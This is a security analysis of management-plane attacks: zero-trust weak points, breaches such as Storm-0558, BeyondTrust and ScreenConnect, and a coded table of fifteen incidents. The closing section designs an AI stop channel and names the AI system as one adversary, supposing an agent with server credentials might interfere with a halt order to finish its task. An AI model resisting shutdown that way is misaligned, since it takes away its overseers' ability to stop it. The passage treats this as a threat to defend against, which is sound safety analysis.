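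The company also has to decide what the enforcement point does when it can't reach the engine. If it lets everyone in, an attacker can get access by knocking the engine offline. If it lets nobody in, an operational error can lock out every administrator, and NIST warns that such an error could stop an entire organisation from functioning. Refusing access is the safer default for a management plane, provided the company has break-glass accounts that don't need the engine. NIST suggests running copies of the engine in several locations, which reduces the risk but doesn't help if the same mistaken rule reaches every copy.

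### Does zero trust make separate networks unnecessary?

Network isolation restricts which machines can send traffic to a console, while zero trust restricts which requests get through, wherever they come from. A company can use either one alone, and people disagree about whether it needs both.

Those who would drop separate management networks argue that isolation protects poorly against anyone already inside, and that companies have to keep adding exceptions for home workers and contractors. NIST observes that many definitions of zero trust stress removing wide perimeter defences such as company firewalls. NIST itself wants remote staff to reach cloud services directly rather than through a company VPN. A customer using a cloud console may have no private network to isolate.

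The opposing view is that without a separate management network, a single flaw in the policy engine would expose everything behind it. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of defeating the policy engine and a 10% chance of getting into the management network. If reaching the console requires both and the two failures are independent, the attacker has a 0.2% chance of reaching it, compared with 2% without the separate network. But if both rely on the same identity provider, that provider becomes a shared weak point, like the login servers NSA warns about, and the separate network adds much less protection.

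NIST's zero-trust design gives little support to abolishing separate networks. SP 800-207 requires the policy engine, policy administrator and policy enforcement points to communicate over a logically separate network that ordinary machines can't access directly. One way it lists to build zero trust is micro-segmentation, which puts small groups of machines on network segments behind their own gateways.

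NIST's 2025 practice guide, SP 1800-35, demonstrates working zero-trust designs, including identity-based ones and a phase with micro-segmentation. According to Cloudflare's *Everything you need to know about NIST's new guidance in "SP 1800-35"*, the guide focuses mainly on the identity-based approach, in which access depends primarily on the requester's privileges. Cloudflare sells zero-trust services, but its description matches NIST's list of demonstrations. An organisation that starts with identity has a workable system sooner, but depends heavily on its identity provider from the beginning.

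Directive 23-02 lets agencies put a management interface behind an enforcement point instead of taking it off the internet. CISA adds in its guidance that the enforcement point should be separate from the device, because a check built into a router may fail along with the router's management page. CISA doesn't require agencies to do both, but it evidently sees the two approaches as compatible, since its diagram of the enforcement-point option keeps the management segments and its list of zero-trust elements includes isolating critical workloads. Firewalls and gateways often serve as enforcement points, so CISA's February 2026 directive on outdated edge devices is also relevant.

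The case for keeping both is strongest for the tools a vendor's own engineers use, because a single flaw there could harm every tenant.

### Moving the target

The main difficulty with zero trust also applies to organisations that keep a separate network:

1. Administrators can reach the systems they manage only if the policy engine approves, and the engine relies on the identity provider's proof.
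2. People configure the engine and the identity provider through consoles, accounts and keys, so these systems have a management plane of their own.
3. Whoever takes over that management plane can approve their own requests, and the systems behind it will accept them as legitimate.
4. Zero trust therefore moves the attacker's target and doesn't remove it.

NIST SP 800-207 warns that anyone who can configure the policy engine's rules may be able to make unapproved changes, and that a compromised policy administrator component could grant access it should refuse. An attacker who can read the rules also learns which accounts are most worth stealing. NIST recommends logging and auditing every change, and restricting the policy tools to dedicated administrator accounts.

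The conclusion follows, but it isn't necessarily a reason to avoid zero trust. A company with forty consoles of varying quality may be unable to protect them all well, and could reasonably prefer to focus on protecting one decision system. But a single failure then does much more damage, particularly when many organisations use the same identity provider.

A company also can't rely on its policy engine to protect the engine itself, because checks against the rules are worthless once an attacker has changed them. Administrator access needs a barrier that doesn't depend on the engine, such as a separate management network or a hardware key that works with a local account.

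### Storm-0558, May and June 2023

In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 attacked the proof that these checks depend on. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry members that investigated major cyber incidents, describes the attack in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group, which had ties to the Chinese state, broke into email accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. This was espionage, and the attackers aren't known to have disabled anything.

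When someone signs in to Microsoft's email service, the identity system issues a token, a piece of data that states who the user is, and signs it with a secret key. The email service checks the signature and lets the user in. Storm-0558 had obtained one of these signing keys, so it could make its own tokens and skip the login.

Microsoft created the key in 2016 and intended to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced this type of key by hand, and stopped doing so in 2021 after the process contributed to a major cloud outage. The key was also meant to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's token validation software let it work for organisations' accounts too. This gave the attackers access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

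Nobody has publicly established how the attackers got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that records a program's memory when the program crashes. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but it corrected the announcement only after six months and repeated questions from the Board.

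Separate networks would not have protected the mailboxes, because users are meant to reach them from the internet. Giving the victims privileged access workstations and just-in-time rights would probably not have helped either, since the attackers didn't use the victims' computers or passwords. Checking device and location at login would not have helped, because the attackers never logged in. The email service could have stopped them by requiring some proof that they couldn't forge with the stolen key.

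The Board found that the attacker could have used the key to access other applications that trusted its signature, including some outside Microsoft. If a management console had accepted tokens signed with that key, the attacker could have issued commands through it.

### Protecting the identity provider

One defense is to keep signing keys in a hardware security module, which signs tokens without releasing the key, so a thief can't copy the key and use it elsewhere years later. The Board recommended this kind of isolated storage, though it accepted that traditional modules may not be practical at every scale. It also recommended replacing keys automatically and often, for example monthly.

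Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that by September 2024 the company had moved its token-signing keys for consumers and organisations into hardware modules, where the keys are replaced automatically. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative* reports that by November 2025 the company had also moved about 95% of the machines that sign tokens for Entra ID, its identity service for organisations, to confidential computing. This protects data in memory while programs use it. These are Microsoft's own figures, but the changes address the weakness the Board described.

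As with ConnectWise's short-lived credentials, an attacker who controls a machine allowed to request signatures can keep requesting them. But the attacker's access ends soon after they lose that machine, which is a large improvement on a key that worked for seven years.

The Board also recommended separate keys for each customer. Oracle's cloud already requires each tenant to have its own key pair. Separate keys would have limited Storm-0558 considerably, but they depend on correct validation. Microsoft had separate keys for consumers and organisations, but a software flaw made the separation ineffective.

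For many of its credentials, Google records each one in a database when issuing it and later accepts only those it finds there, so a forged token fails even with a genuine signature. The Board notes that this can't work for third-party services that rely on a cloud company's identity provider. Many vendors' management consoles are such services, so they can't use one of the best defences against forged tokens.

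Another response is to split administrative duties so that no one person can change the access rules, approve the change and delete the record of it. This helps against a dishonest employee or a stolen administrator account. It may not have helped against Storm-0558, because a stolen signing key works outside the identity provider and doesn't require changing any rule.

The IT company would be better protected if its console required both a token from the identity provider and a certificate that the company issues from a separate system and stores in the technician's privileged access workstation (PAW). A thief with the identity provider's signing key could forge the token but would still need a PAW. The company would have to maintain the second system, and the benefit disappears if its administrators log in to that system through the same identity provider.

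The remaining option is to have an independent party monitor what the identity provider allows. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the 2023 intrusion. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual mailbox access. It used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department didn't have that licence, so it couldn't examine earlier access to its mailboxes even after Microsoft warned it.

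This worked because the log recorded what happened to the mailboxes, not just what the identity system had approved. CISA reproduced part of the attack and concluded that the attackers couldn't have avoided creating the log entries. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months.

But monitoring was slow even at the State Department, which did it well. The first known access was on 15 May, and the department noticed the anomalies on 15 June. It had spent three years learning to recognise suspicious mailbox access, and the alert had raised false alarms before. A dental practice couldn't build this kind of monitoring itself, though a specialist firm might run it for many small customers. A month's delay is harmful in espionage, but an attacker who only wants to erase machines could finish in minutes.

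Of these replies, requiring a second, independent proof comes closest to answering the argument, because an attacker who takes over the identity provider would still need that proof. Storing keys in hardware makes theft less likely, and using separate keys for each customer limits the damage. Monitoring mainly shortens an attack that has already succeeded.

### BeyondTrust, December 2024 and October 2026

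Attackers can also target enforcement points. IT staff use BeyondTrust's Remote Support product to connect to distant computers and repair them. They log in to a BeyondTrust server or appliance, which connects them to the machines they are allowed to manage. The server or appliance acts as an enforcement point in NIST's terms, and it can also store passwords and other secrets for the systems behind it.

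In December 2024 attackers got into the US Treasury Department through this product. hackernoobtips' *BeyondTrust RCE exploited in the wild*, a page on an anonymous security site, says the attackers reached several workstations and the office that administers sanctions. It attributes the breach to flaws in BeyondTrust's products and to a Chinese group called Silk Typhoon. The Treasury told the Senate at the time that the attackers had a stolen key that BeyondTrust used to secure its cloud support service. Both accounts could be true if the attackers used a flaw to obtain the key. If the Treasury's account is right, the attack resembled Storm-0558's, because one vendor key overrode the checks customers relied on.

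The October 2026 case involved an appliance that a customer ran itself. BeyondTrust disclosed on 15 October that a group called Armory Castle, also linked to China, had exploited a previously unknown flaw on 29 August. The product checks outsiders, but it had an implicit trust zone inside it. The Hacker News' *China-Linked Hackers Exploited BeyondTrust Zero-Day to Take Over Remote Support Servers* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that internal components "did not adequately validate the origin of the messages" they received.

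The attackers gained full control of the appliance and used it to reach other systems. Greig (2026) reports in *Suspected Chinese espionage attackers abusing BeyondTrust IT support zero-day* that they could obtain every credential stored on it. The checks on those systems would not necessarily have stopped them, since a valid password looks the same whether an attacker or a technician uses it.

BeyondTrust had confirmed the August attack on only one appliance. That number could grow, because the group has previously attacked widely once a flaw became public, before customers could install the patch. BeyondTrust had patched its cloud customers by 9 October, but those with their own appliances had to install the update themselves, as Kaseya's self-hosted customers did in 2021. BeyondTrust also believes that the group uses AI to develop its attacks, which would leave customers less time to react.

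*Chinese APT Exploited BeyondTrust Vulnerability as Zero-Day* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers deleted logs. A customer who relied on the appliance's own records could therefore have missed the attack. BeyondTrust began investigating only on 27 September, after an attack on another company's devices became public. Google Cloud found that this group and related ones had stayed undetected for an average of 393 days in earlier intrusions, partly by hiding on appliances that can't run ordinary security monitoring.

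*BeyondTrust Patches Authentication Bypass Vulnerabilities* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in July 2026 BeyondTrust fixed four more flaws in Remote Support and its sister product, including two critical ones that let attackers bypass the login. Customers should therefore plan for the enforcement point to fail. The flaws don't prove that BeyondTrust's products are worse than its competitors', because popular access products attract more scrutiny than most software.

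CISA's advice to put a separate enforcement point in front of a management interface could protect the appliance's administrative page, but it is harder to apply to the rest of the product, which may have to accept connections from computers in many places. The customer can do more to contain a compromised appliance. It can use network filters to restrict which machines the appliance can contact, send the appliance's logs to a server the appliance can't alter, and avoid storing permanent passwords on it. If each important system requires the technician's own hardware key, an attacker on the appliance can't log in to those systems at will, but could still interfere with a session a technician opens through it.

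## How often breaches came from lapses in these measures

Some of the attacks described so far succeeded because a measure was missing, while in others the attackers got past one that was in place. Selected examples could support either pattern, so estimating how often breaches come from lapses requires a fixed rule for choosing cases. A lapse means one of the five measures was absent or misconfigured at the time of the breach.

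### The counting rule

An incident counts if it meets three conditions:

- It took place between 2020 and 2026.
- Attackers gained command of a system that manages other organisations' computers or a large number of devices.
- Somebody has published at least part of the cause.

The second condition excludes the outages at Facebook and Rogers, which involved no attacker, and the many attacks in which criminals bring their own management software. The Hacker News' *Attackers Abuse MSP360 to Deploy ScreenConnect in Dual-RMM Phishing Attacks* (2026) describes one such campaign, in which emails disguised as meeting invitations tricked people into installing a legitimate RMM program. The attackers controlled those computers, but they didn't take over anyone's management plane.

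Each case then gets one of five codes for each measure:

- "Would block" means the measure was absent, and with it the attackers could not have gained command by the route they used.
- "Would limit" means the measure was absent, and with it the attackers would have got in but reached fewer systems or had less time.
- "Bypassed" means the measure was in place and the attackers got around it.
- "Not relevant" means the measure would not have changed the outcome.
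- "Not disclosed" means that public accounts don't establish whether the measure was in place or would have helped.

A misconfigured measure counts as absent. Each gap counts once, under the measure that addresses it most directly, so the home computer in the LastPass case counts under privileged access workstations and not under separation. Narrow roles and second-person approval count under just-in-time rights. When the evidence is close, the case gets the weaker code.

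### Seven more cases

In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to Orion, SolarWinds' network-management program. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and the White House said the attackers then compromised about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that a firewall blocking the Orion server's outgoing internet connections would have neutralised the code, and that it had seen networks where this worked.

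JumpCloud, which manages logins and devices for other companies, traced a June 2023 breach to a targeted phishing email. The attackers, whom security firms linked to North Korea, used JumpCloud's command system against fewer than five customers and fewer than ten devices. JumpCloud hasn't said which safeguards the attackers encountered between the email and the command system.

A few months later an attacker used a service account's password to enter the customer-support system of Okta, a large identity provider. An employee had probably saved the password to a personal Google account while using a work laptop. Okta reported that the attacker took files belonging to 134 customers and used login sessions from them to hijack accounts at five of those customers. Okta then barred personal Google profiles from work laptops and let customers tie administrators' sessions to a network location.

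Microsoft announced in January 2024 that a Russian state group it calls Midnight Blizzard had read the email of some senior Microsoft leaders. The group had guessed the password of an account that lacked multifactor authentication in an old test tenant. A test application in that tenant still had high privileges in Microsoft's corporate systems.

Companies use the FortiManager console to control many Fortinet firewalls. In October 2024 Fortinet disclosed a flaw that let outsiders run commands on the console without logging in. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that attackers had been exploiting the flaw since June and had potentially compromised more than 50 consoles. As a workaround, Fortinet advised some customers to accept connections only from listed IP addresses.

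According to The Hacker News' *3BB Attacker Used MeshCentral Backdoor for Root Access, Targeted Subscriber Credentials* (2026), the research firm Hunt.io found a server in June 2026 that an attacker had left open on the internet. Files on it recorded that the attacker had full control of several machines inside 3BB, one of Thailand's largest broadband providers, and used a legitimate management tool to keep it. The server also held tools for attacking 3BB's VPN gateway, which was running outdated firmware, but Hunt.io found no evidence that those tools had worked. How the attacker got in is unknown.

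Service providers use ScreenConnect, a ConnectWise product, to control their clients' computers. Otto (2026), in *Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say*, reports that on 11 November 2026 an intruder sent commands through several cloud-hosted ScreenConnect consoles and installed rogue software on at least 288 computers at 48 organisations. About a third of them were compromised within ten minutes. Huntress traced the commands to RMM+, an independent add-on that lets other programs control ScreenConnect. The add-on relied on one shared key, which was blank by default in two versions, instead of ScreenConnect's accounts, roles and second login check. Huntress found that somebody had usually installed the add-on for a project and then left it in place.

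Accounts of the cause differ. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Deploy Malware in Fresh ScreenConnect Campaign*, describes a vulnerability in the add-on, while ConnectWise said it had found none in ScreenConnect itself. Huntress initially suggested stolen credentials or hijacked sessions, according to Greig (2026), in *ConnectWise investigates ScreenConnect breaches after reports of incidents at nearly 50 organizations*. Researchers at Blackpoint Cyber told Greig that the attackers' toolkit exploited a ScreenConnect flaw that already had a patch. The toolkit had several functions, so more than one of these accounts could be true. The code below follows Huntress's later explanation.

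These intrusions could also spread from clients' machines to those of the technicians who manage them. Huntress' *Rogue ScreenConnect Installations Across Unrelated Hosts Suggest Worm-Like Activity* (2026) describes an earlier wave in August, in which connecting to an infected computer could infect the technician's own. Jones (2026) reports almost 690,000 file-transfer requests in less than a month in *Critical flaw in ScreenConnect exploited to run malicious files*. A technician's everyday laptop is badly exposed to this kind of spread, but nobody has published what kind of computers the affected technicians used.

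### The table

| Case | Way in | Separation | PAW | Just-in-time rights | Zero trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Corrupted update | Would limit | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Kaseya, 2021 | Flaw | Would block | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Viasat, 2022 | Credential | Would limit | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not relevant |
| LastPass, 2022 | Credential | Not relevant | Would block | Would limit | Not relevant |
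| Storm-0558, 2023 | Credential | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | Bypassed |
| JumpCloud, 2023 | Credential | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Okta, 2023 | Credential | Not relevant | Would block | Would limit | Would limit |
| Midnight Blizzard, 2024 | Credential | Not relevant | Not relevant | Would limit | Would block |
| FortiManager, 2024 | Flaw | Would block | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant |
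| BeyondTrust, 2024 | Credential | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not disclosed | Bypassed |
| Stryker, 2026 | Not disclosed | Not relevant | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| 3BB, 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| BeyondTrust, 2026 | Flaw | Not disclosed | Not relevant | Not disclosed | Bypassed |
| ConnectWise Cloud Backup, 2026 | Credential | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Would limit | Would limit |
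| ScreenConnect, 2026 | Disputed | Not relevant | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Would block |

"Credential" covers stolen passwords, keys and sessions, including those obtained by deception. Out-of-band networks have no column because no public account of these cases names a missing one as a cause. The isolation they provide counts under separation, and the access they give administrators during an outage affects recovery more than whether attackers get in.

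In nine of the fifteen cases (60%), at least one measure that would have blocked or limited the attack was missing. In six of those nine, a missing measure would have blocked the route the attackers used. In three other cases, the attackers bypassed a measure that was in place. In the remaining three (JumpCloud, Stryker and 3BB), too little is public to tell whether there was a lapse. Excluding these three unclear cases, the share with a lapse is nine of twelve (75%). If all three involved a lapse, the share would be twelve of fifteen (80%).

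Three of the cases fit the counting rule only loosely, because the attackers in the LastPass, Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard breaches copied data and aren't known to have commanded any devices. Leaving these cases out barely changes the shares, which become seven of twelve, or seven of nine without the undisclosed cases.

Some of the codes are debatable. Stryker probably did not require a second person to approve erasing devices, and counting that as a lapse would raise the total to ten. ScreenConnect arguably had login checks that the add-on bypassed, and coding it that way would lower the total to eight. With so few cases, each such decision changes the result by about seven percentage points.

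Separation, just-in-time rights and zero trust each account for four lapses, and PAWs for two. Just-in-time rights would not clearly have blocked any of the attacks, which fits the earlier point that an attacker can wait for an administrator's next elevation. But the just-in-time column has the most undisclosed entries, eight of fifteen. Companies rarely disclose how long their administrators' rights last, so the table gives little evidence of how often standing privilege was to blame.

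### Stolen credentials, software flaws and corrupted updates

Eight of the fifteen cases began with a credential. In three of them, a measure that was not in place would have blocked the breach, and in two it would have limited the breach. In two others, Storm-0558 and the 2024 BeyondTrust breach, the attackers bypassed the checks by using a vendor's own key. The relevant details of the eighth case, JumpCloud, are undisclosed. The five measures mostly govern who can use a credential, from where and for how long, so we would expect them to work well against breaches that begin with one.

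None of the five measures repairs faulty code, but separation would still have blocked two of the three attacks that began with a software flaw, Kaseya and FortiManager, by keeping outsiders from contacting the server. An attacker who already had a foothold inside the permitted network could have used the same flaw. Some operators need the server to accept connections from devices in many places, and for them separation might only have limited the damage. In the third attack, the flaw was in the BeyondTrust appliance that did the checking.

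The SolarWinds breach is the only one in the table that came through a corrupted update. A customer who had adopted all five measures would still have installed the update, since it came from the real vendor with a valid signature. The measures could help only after installation. The malicious code had to contact the attackers before it was of much use to them, and a management network with default-deny rules in both directions would have prevented that contact, but many operators filter only incoming connections.

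The balance between credentials and flaws also depends on which incidents become well known. Sophos has documented three smaller attacks on service providers' tools that could be added to the table. In *Qilin affiliates spear-phish MSP ScreenConnect admin, targeting customers downstream*, attackers tricked an administrator into giving up a login. The other two involved flaws, though Sophos has only medium confidence in the cause it gives in *DragonForce actors target SimpleHelp vulnerabilities to attack MSP, customers*. In *N-able N-central exploitation results in RMM tool deployment*, attackers used a login bypass in August 2026, and Sophos found one victim among its customers. Adding all three would change the tally from eight breaches through credentials and three through flaws to nine and five.

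### What the large breach reports measure

Two annual reports cover far more incidents, though neither records whether victims had the five measures.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that, among 19,905 breaches that didn't result from error or insider misuse, attackers got in through a software flaw in 31%, up from 20% a year earlier, and with stolen credentials in 13%. The report covers more than 31,000 incidents in 145 countries, of which over 22,000 were confirmed breaches. Almost a hundred organisations contributed cases, including investigators, insurers and police forces. The incidents date from roughly November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

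Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Where Mandiant could identify how attackers got in, they exploited flaws in 32% of cases. They used stolen credentials in 9%, down from 16% in 2024. The headline figures don't include the number of cases, so readers can't work out how precise these percentages are.

In both reports, flaws outnumber stolen credentials by more than two to one, while the table has nearly three credential cases for each flaw. Part of the difference comes from definitions. Verizon counts stolen credentials separately from phishing (16%) and pretexting (6%), in which an attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story. Together the three come to 35%, slightly more than flaws. In Mandiant's report, stolen credentials, voice phishing and email phishing total 26%. Both totals overstate credential theft, because some phishing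 delivers malware instead. Security Point Break (2026) notes that Verizon's credential figure fell partly because Verizon moved pretexting into its own category.

The reports also count different events. Verizon defines a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data. An attacker who took over a console and erased every device without copying anything would cause an incident but not a breach, so the entry figures may leave out the attacks that matter most for a management plane. Both reports classify only how attackers first got in. If an attacker enters through a flaw in a web server and then uses an administrator's saved password to reach the console, the reports count the case as a flaw, even though separation or a PAW might have stopped the attacker at the second step.

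Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data, but third-party compromise was the way in for only 5% of those in Mandiant's. Verizon's category is much wider and includes problems with suppliers' software, whereas Mandiant counts cases in which attackers use one organisation's accounts or infrastructure to enter another. A takeover of a vendor management plane fits Mandiant's definition better, so 5% is probably closer to its share of serious intrusions, though that figure also includes other supplier breaches.

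Mandiant's case descriptions are more useful here than its percentages. Mandiant found that ransomware groups now systematically attack backups, identity services and the management planes of virtual machines, so that victims can't recover without paying. In two recent cases, attackers destroyed the backups after taking over the accounts that connected a backup product to the virtual machines' management system. Mandiant also warns against tying that management system to the office directory, which is the shared-directory problem described earlier.

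### Red teams and official inquiries

CISA's red teams attack organisations that ask to be tested. In fiscal year 2023, CISA and the US Coast Guard carried out 143 broader risk and vulnerability assessments. Testers used valid accounts for 41% of their successful entries. They chose methods likely to work in a limited time, so this figure measures weaknesses rather than which methods criminals use most.

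CISA has also published accounts of individual red-team exercises. In one from November 2024, the team entered a critical infrastructure organisation through a hidden remote-control page that an earlier tester had left on a server. It moved from the outer network to the inner one and took over the organisation's directory and several sensitive business systems. CISA faulted the organisation for relying too much on security software on individual machines and too little on network protections. In an earlier exercise at a federal agency, the team went unnoticed for five months.

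These organisations had volunteered for a test and were not selected because criminals had breached them. The tests therefore suggest that lapses are common among organisations in general, so finding lapses among victims is weaker evidence that the lapses caused the breaches.

Official inquiries have the best evidence about single cases, since they can demand internal documents. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the Storm-0558 intrusion preventable and blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft. The table lists that case as a bypass because the errors were in how Microsoft handled keys and checked tokens, not in a lack of zero trust. Counting every avoidable error would therefore give a higher total than counting lapses in these five measures. The ICO's findings on LastPass point more directly to a missing measure. In 2025 the ICO also fined Advanced, a software supplier to the UK's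 National Health Service, after attackers entered through a customer account without multi-factor login.

But inquiries cover very few incidents, and usually ones where officials already suspect something went wrong. The US government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, and no comparable inquiry into any of the five 2026 cases appears to be public.

### Why a high share doesn't prove cause

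A finding that 80% of breached firms lacked PAWs would be strong evidence for buying them only if a much smaller share of firms in general lacked them.

Take 1,000 firms, of which ten suffer a breach in a given year. Eight of the ten had no PAWs. The relative risk is the breach rate among firms without PAWs divided by the rate among firms with them:

| Firms without PAWs | Breach rate without PAWs | Breach rate with PAWs | Relative risk |
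|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 8 of 500, or 1.6% | 2 of 500, or 0.4% | 4 |
| 800 (80%) | 8 of 800, or 1% | 2 of 200, or 1% | 1 |
| 900 (90%) | 8 of 900, or 0.9% | 2 of 100, or 2% | 0.44 |

If half of all firms lack PAWs, a firm without them is four times as likely to suffer a breach as a firm with them. If 80% lack them, PAWs make no apparent difference. If 90% lack them, firms with PAWs have more than twice the breach rate of firms without them. The number of breached firms and their lapses are the same in all three rows.

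In general, if *p* is the share of breached firms that lack a measure and *q* is the share of all firms that lack it, the relative risk is

*p*(1 − *q*) / *q*(1 − *p*).

Even a relative risk of 4 wouldn't prove that PAWs prevent breaches. Firms that buy them probably also install updates faster and employ more security staff, which might account for the difference. If PAWs alone explained it, giving them to all 1,000 firms would reduce the expected number of breaches from ten to four. The comparison could also hide a real benefit, because large companies are more likely to own PAWs and also attract more determined attackers.

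The result of nine cases in twelve can't directly replace *p*, because it counts cases with a lapse in any of the measures, and only where the lapse mattered to the attack. Calculating a relative risk for PAWs requires knowing how many of the fifteen victims lacked them, whether or not their absence mattered. Public accounts seldom include this.

### The missing denominator

Nobody seems to have good figures for *q* either, whether for PAWs or for just-in-time rights.

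The few partial figures suggest lapses are common. As noted earlier, 88 of 102 federal agencies, and later 78, were missing at least one of CISA's mandatory cloud policies. Suppose 80% of breached agencies had been missing at least one. Agencies missing a policy would then have been about 0.6 times as likely to be breached as those missing none, using the first figure, or 1.2 times as likely, using the second. So even if most breached agencies had been missing a policy, this could have had almost no effect on their risk of a breach.

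Verizon's data covers suppliers in general, not only those that attackers breached. It tracked 7,513 cases in which multi-factor login was missing or badly set up on third parties' cloud accounts. Only 23% of the third-party organisations fully fixed the problem. Half of the findings were resolved within a month, but resolving half of those on weak passwords and misconfigured permissions took almost eight months.

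Insurers could measure this better, because they know which controls their customers report having and which customers later make claims. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared the two in 2023 and found that organisations that applied secure baseline settings to their systems were over five times less likely to have a cyber incident. This is a relative risk, but customers described their own controls, and those who applied these settings may differ in other ways.

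The SolarWinds breach was close to an experiment, since thousands of customers received the same malicious update. CISA saw no further exploitation on networks whose firewalls had blocked the code's connections. But the attackers pursued only about 100 of up to 18,000 customers, so nearly all the customers without such a firewall also escaped further exploitation. On their own, these outcomes are weak evidence that blocking works, but the technical explanation for why it works is convincing.

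### Hindsight and selective disclosure

Judgements that a measure "would have blocked" an attack are biased by hindsight. An investigator who knows the attacker's route can nearly always find one more check that would have closed it. Before the attack, the organisation had hundreds of possible gaps and no way of knowing which would matter.

An attacker blocked on one route may also try another. Storm-0940, the group behind the ConnectWise Cloud Backup attack, failed against most of its targets but still gained lasting privileged access at many organisations, as Microsoft acknowledged in Greig (2026), *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*. In several instances this took less than three hours. Blocking one route may delay such a group only briefly. "Would block" is therefore an upper limit on a measure's benefit, particularly against attackers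 with a specific target. It is a fairer estimate for criminals who pick the easiest victim.

A researcher could reduce hindsight bias by giving the coders a description of each organisation's controls without telling them whether or how attackers got in. The coders would predict the weak points, and the researcher would compare their predictions with what happened. The study would also need such descriptions for organisations that were never breached, and companies rarely publish them.

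Companies also choose what to disclose. In 2025, ConnectWise confirmed an earlier attack on ScreenConnect customers but gave neither the date of the breach nor the number of customers affected, according to CRN's *ConnectWise Confirms ScreenConnect Cyberattack, Says Systems Now Secure*. TechRadar's *ConnectWise hit by nation-state cyberattack, some ScreenConnect customer systems affected* lists several flaws that ConnectWise had recently fixed, but it was unconfirmed whether the attackers had used any of them. The table omits this breach because too little has been published about its cause to code it.

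In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined four technology companies, Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast, for playing down how the SolarWinds attackers had affected them. All four settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Companies' secrecy about how they were breached probably makes lapses look rarer than they are, since a company has more reason to hide a missing login check than a skilled attacker. Other sources make lapses look more common, because regulators publish detailed findings mainly when they punish somebody, and security companies tend to emphasise gaps that their products fill. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

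Sometimes a company cannot disclose how attackers got in because it cannot find out. Mandiant reports that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, while some espionage groups stay inside a network for more than a year. By the time anybody investigates, the evidence of how they entered has probably gone. A requirement to publish the cause of every breach would not help in those cases unless it also required companies to keep their logs longer.

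## What an AI stop channel must do, and against whom

Most of the management planes in those fifteen cases could install software, run scripts or change logins, and the attackers used whichever function suited them. A stop channel is a management plane with one main command. It is the whole path of an authorised order to halt an AI system, from the person who issues it, through the network that carries it and the machines that execute it, to the evidence that the system has halted.

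A stop channel whose only command is to halt a model limits the damage from a takeover. An attacker can't use it to copy data or to install ransomware, as the Kaseya attackers did with VSA. The attacker could still halt the model at a bad moment or prevent anyone else from halting it.

### Two requirements

A stop channel must deliver valid orders even when the main network is down or an attacker controls part of it. It must also block invalid orders, which would otherwise cause false stops.

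It's hard to do both well. Suppose a company can send the stop order over three independent paths. Each path is down 5% of the time, and attackers have a 1% chance each year of taking it over.

| Rule | Chance that a valid order fails | Chance of a false stop in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The company has only one path | 5% | 1% |
| The order can arrive by any of the three paths | 0.0125% | 3% |
| The order must arrive by all three paths | 14% | 0.0001% |

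Adding paths makes a valid order more likely to arrive but gives attackers more places to send a false one. Requiring all the paths to agree has the opposite effect. More reliable equipment would improve the middle column and better security would improve the last one, but the company would still have to choose a rule.

How easy it should be to stop an AI system depends partly on what the system does and how quickly staff can restart it. If they can reverse a false stop in ten minutes, the company can reasonably make stopping easy. But restarting can take much longer, as when ConnectWise deliberately shut down its backup service and customers waited eleven days to get it back.

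Emergency shutdown systems are common in other industries. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Designers of those systems guard mainly against broken parts and human error, but an AI stop channel also has to work when people, and possibly an AI system, are trying to make it fail.

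### Three adversaries

Outside attackers might want to cause a false stop or prevent a real one. An extortionist could cause a false stop to interrupt a service that thousands of businesses use. Someone using a hijacked model to attack others would want it to keep running, and might try to disable the channel first. An attacker might also impersonate the official or executive who has authority to order a stop, without tampering with the channel's technology.

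Insiders already have some of the access an attacker would need. A dishonest employee could halt the system to harm the company, or block a valid stop by doing nothing. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), includes a developer's commercial or legal reluctance among the reasons a shutdown might fail. A channel that only the developer's staff can use fails if they refuse to use it.

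The third adversary is the AI system itself, when it holds credentials in the environment where it runs. A model that only answers questions can affect the channel only through the people who read its answers, but an agent that administers servers is in much the same position as an insider and can act at any hour. It may interfere with a stop simply because the stop would prevent it from finishing a task, even if it isn't hostile to people.

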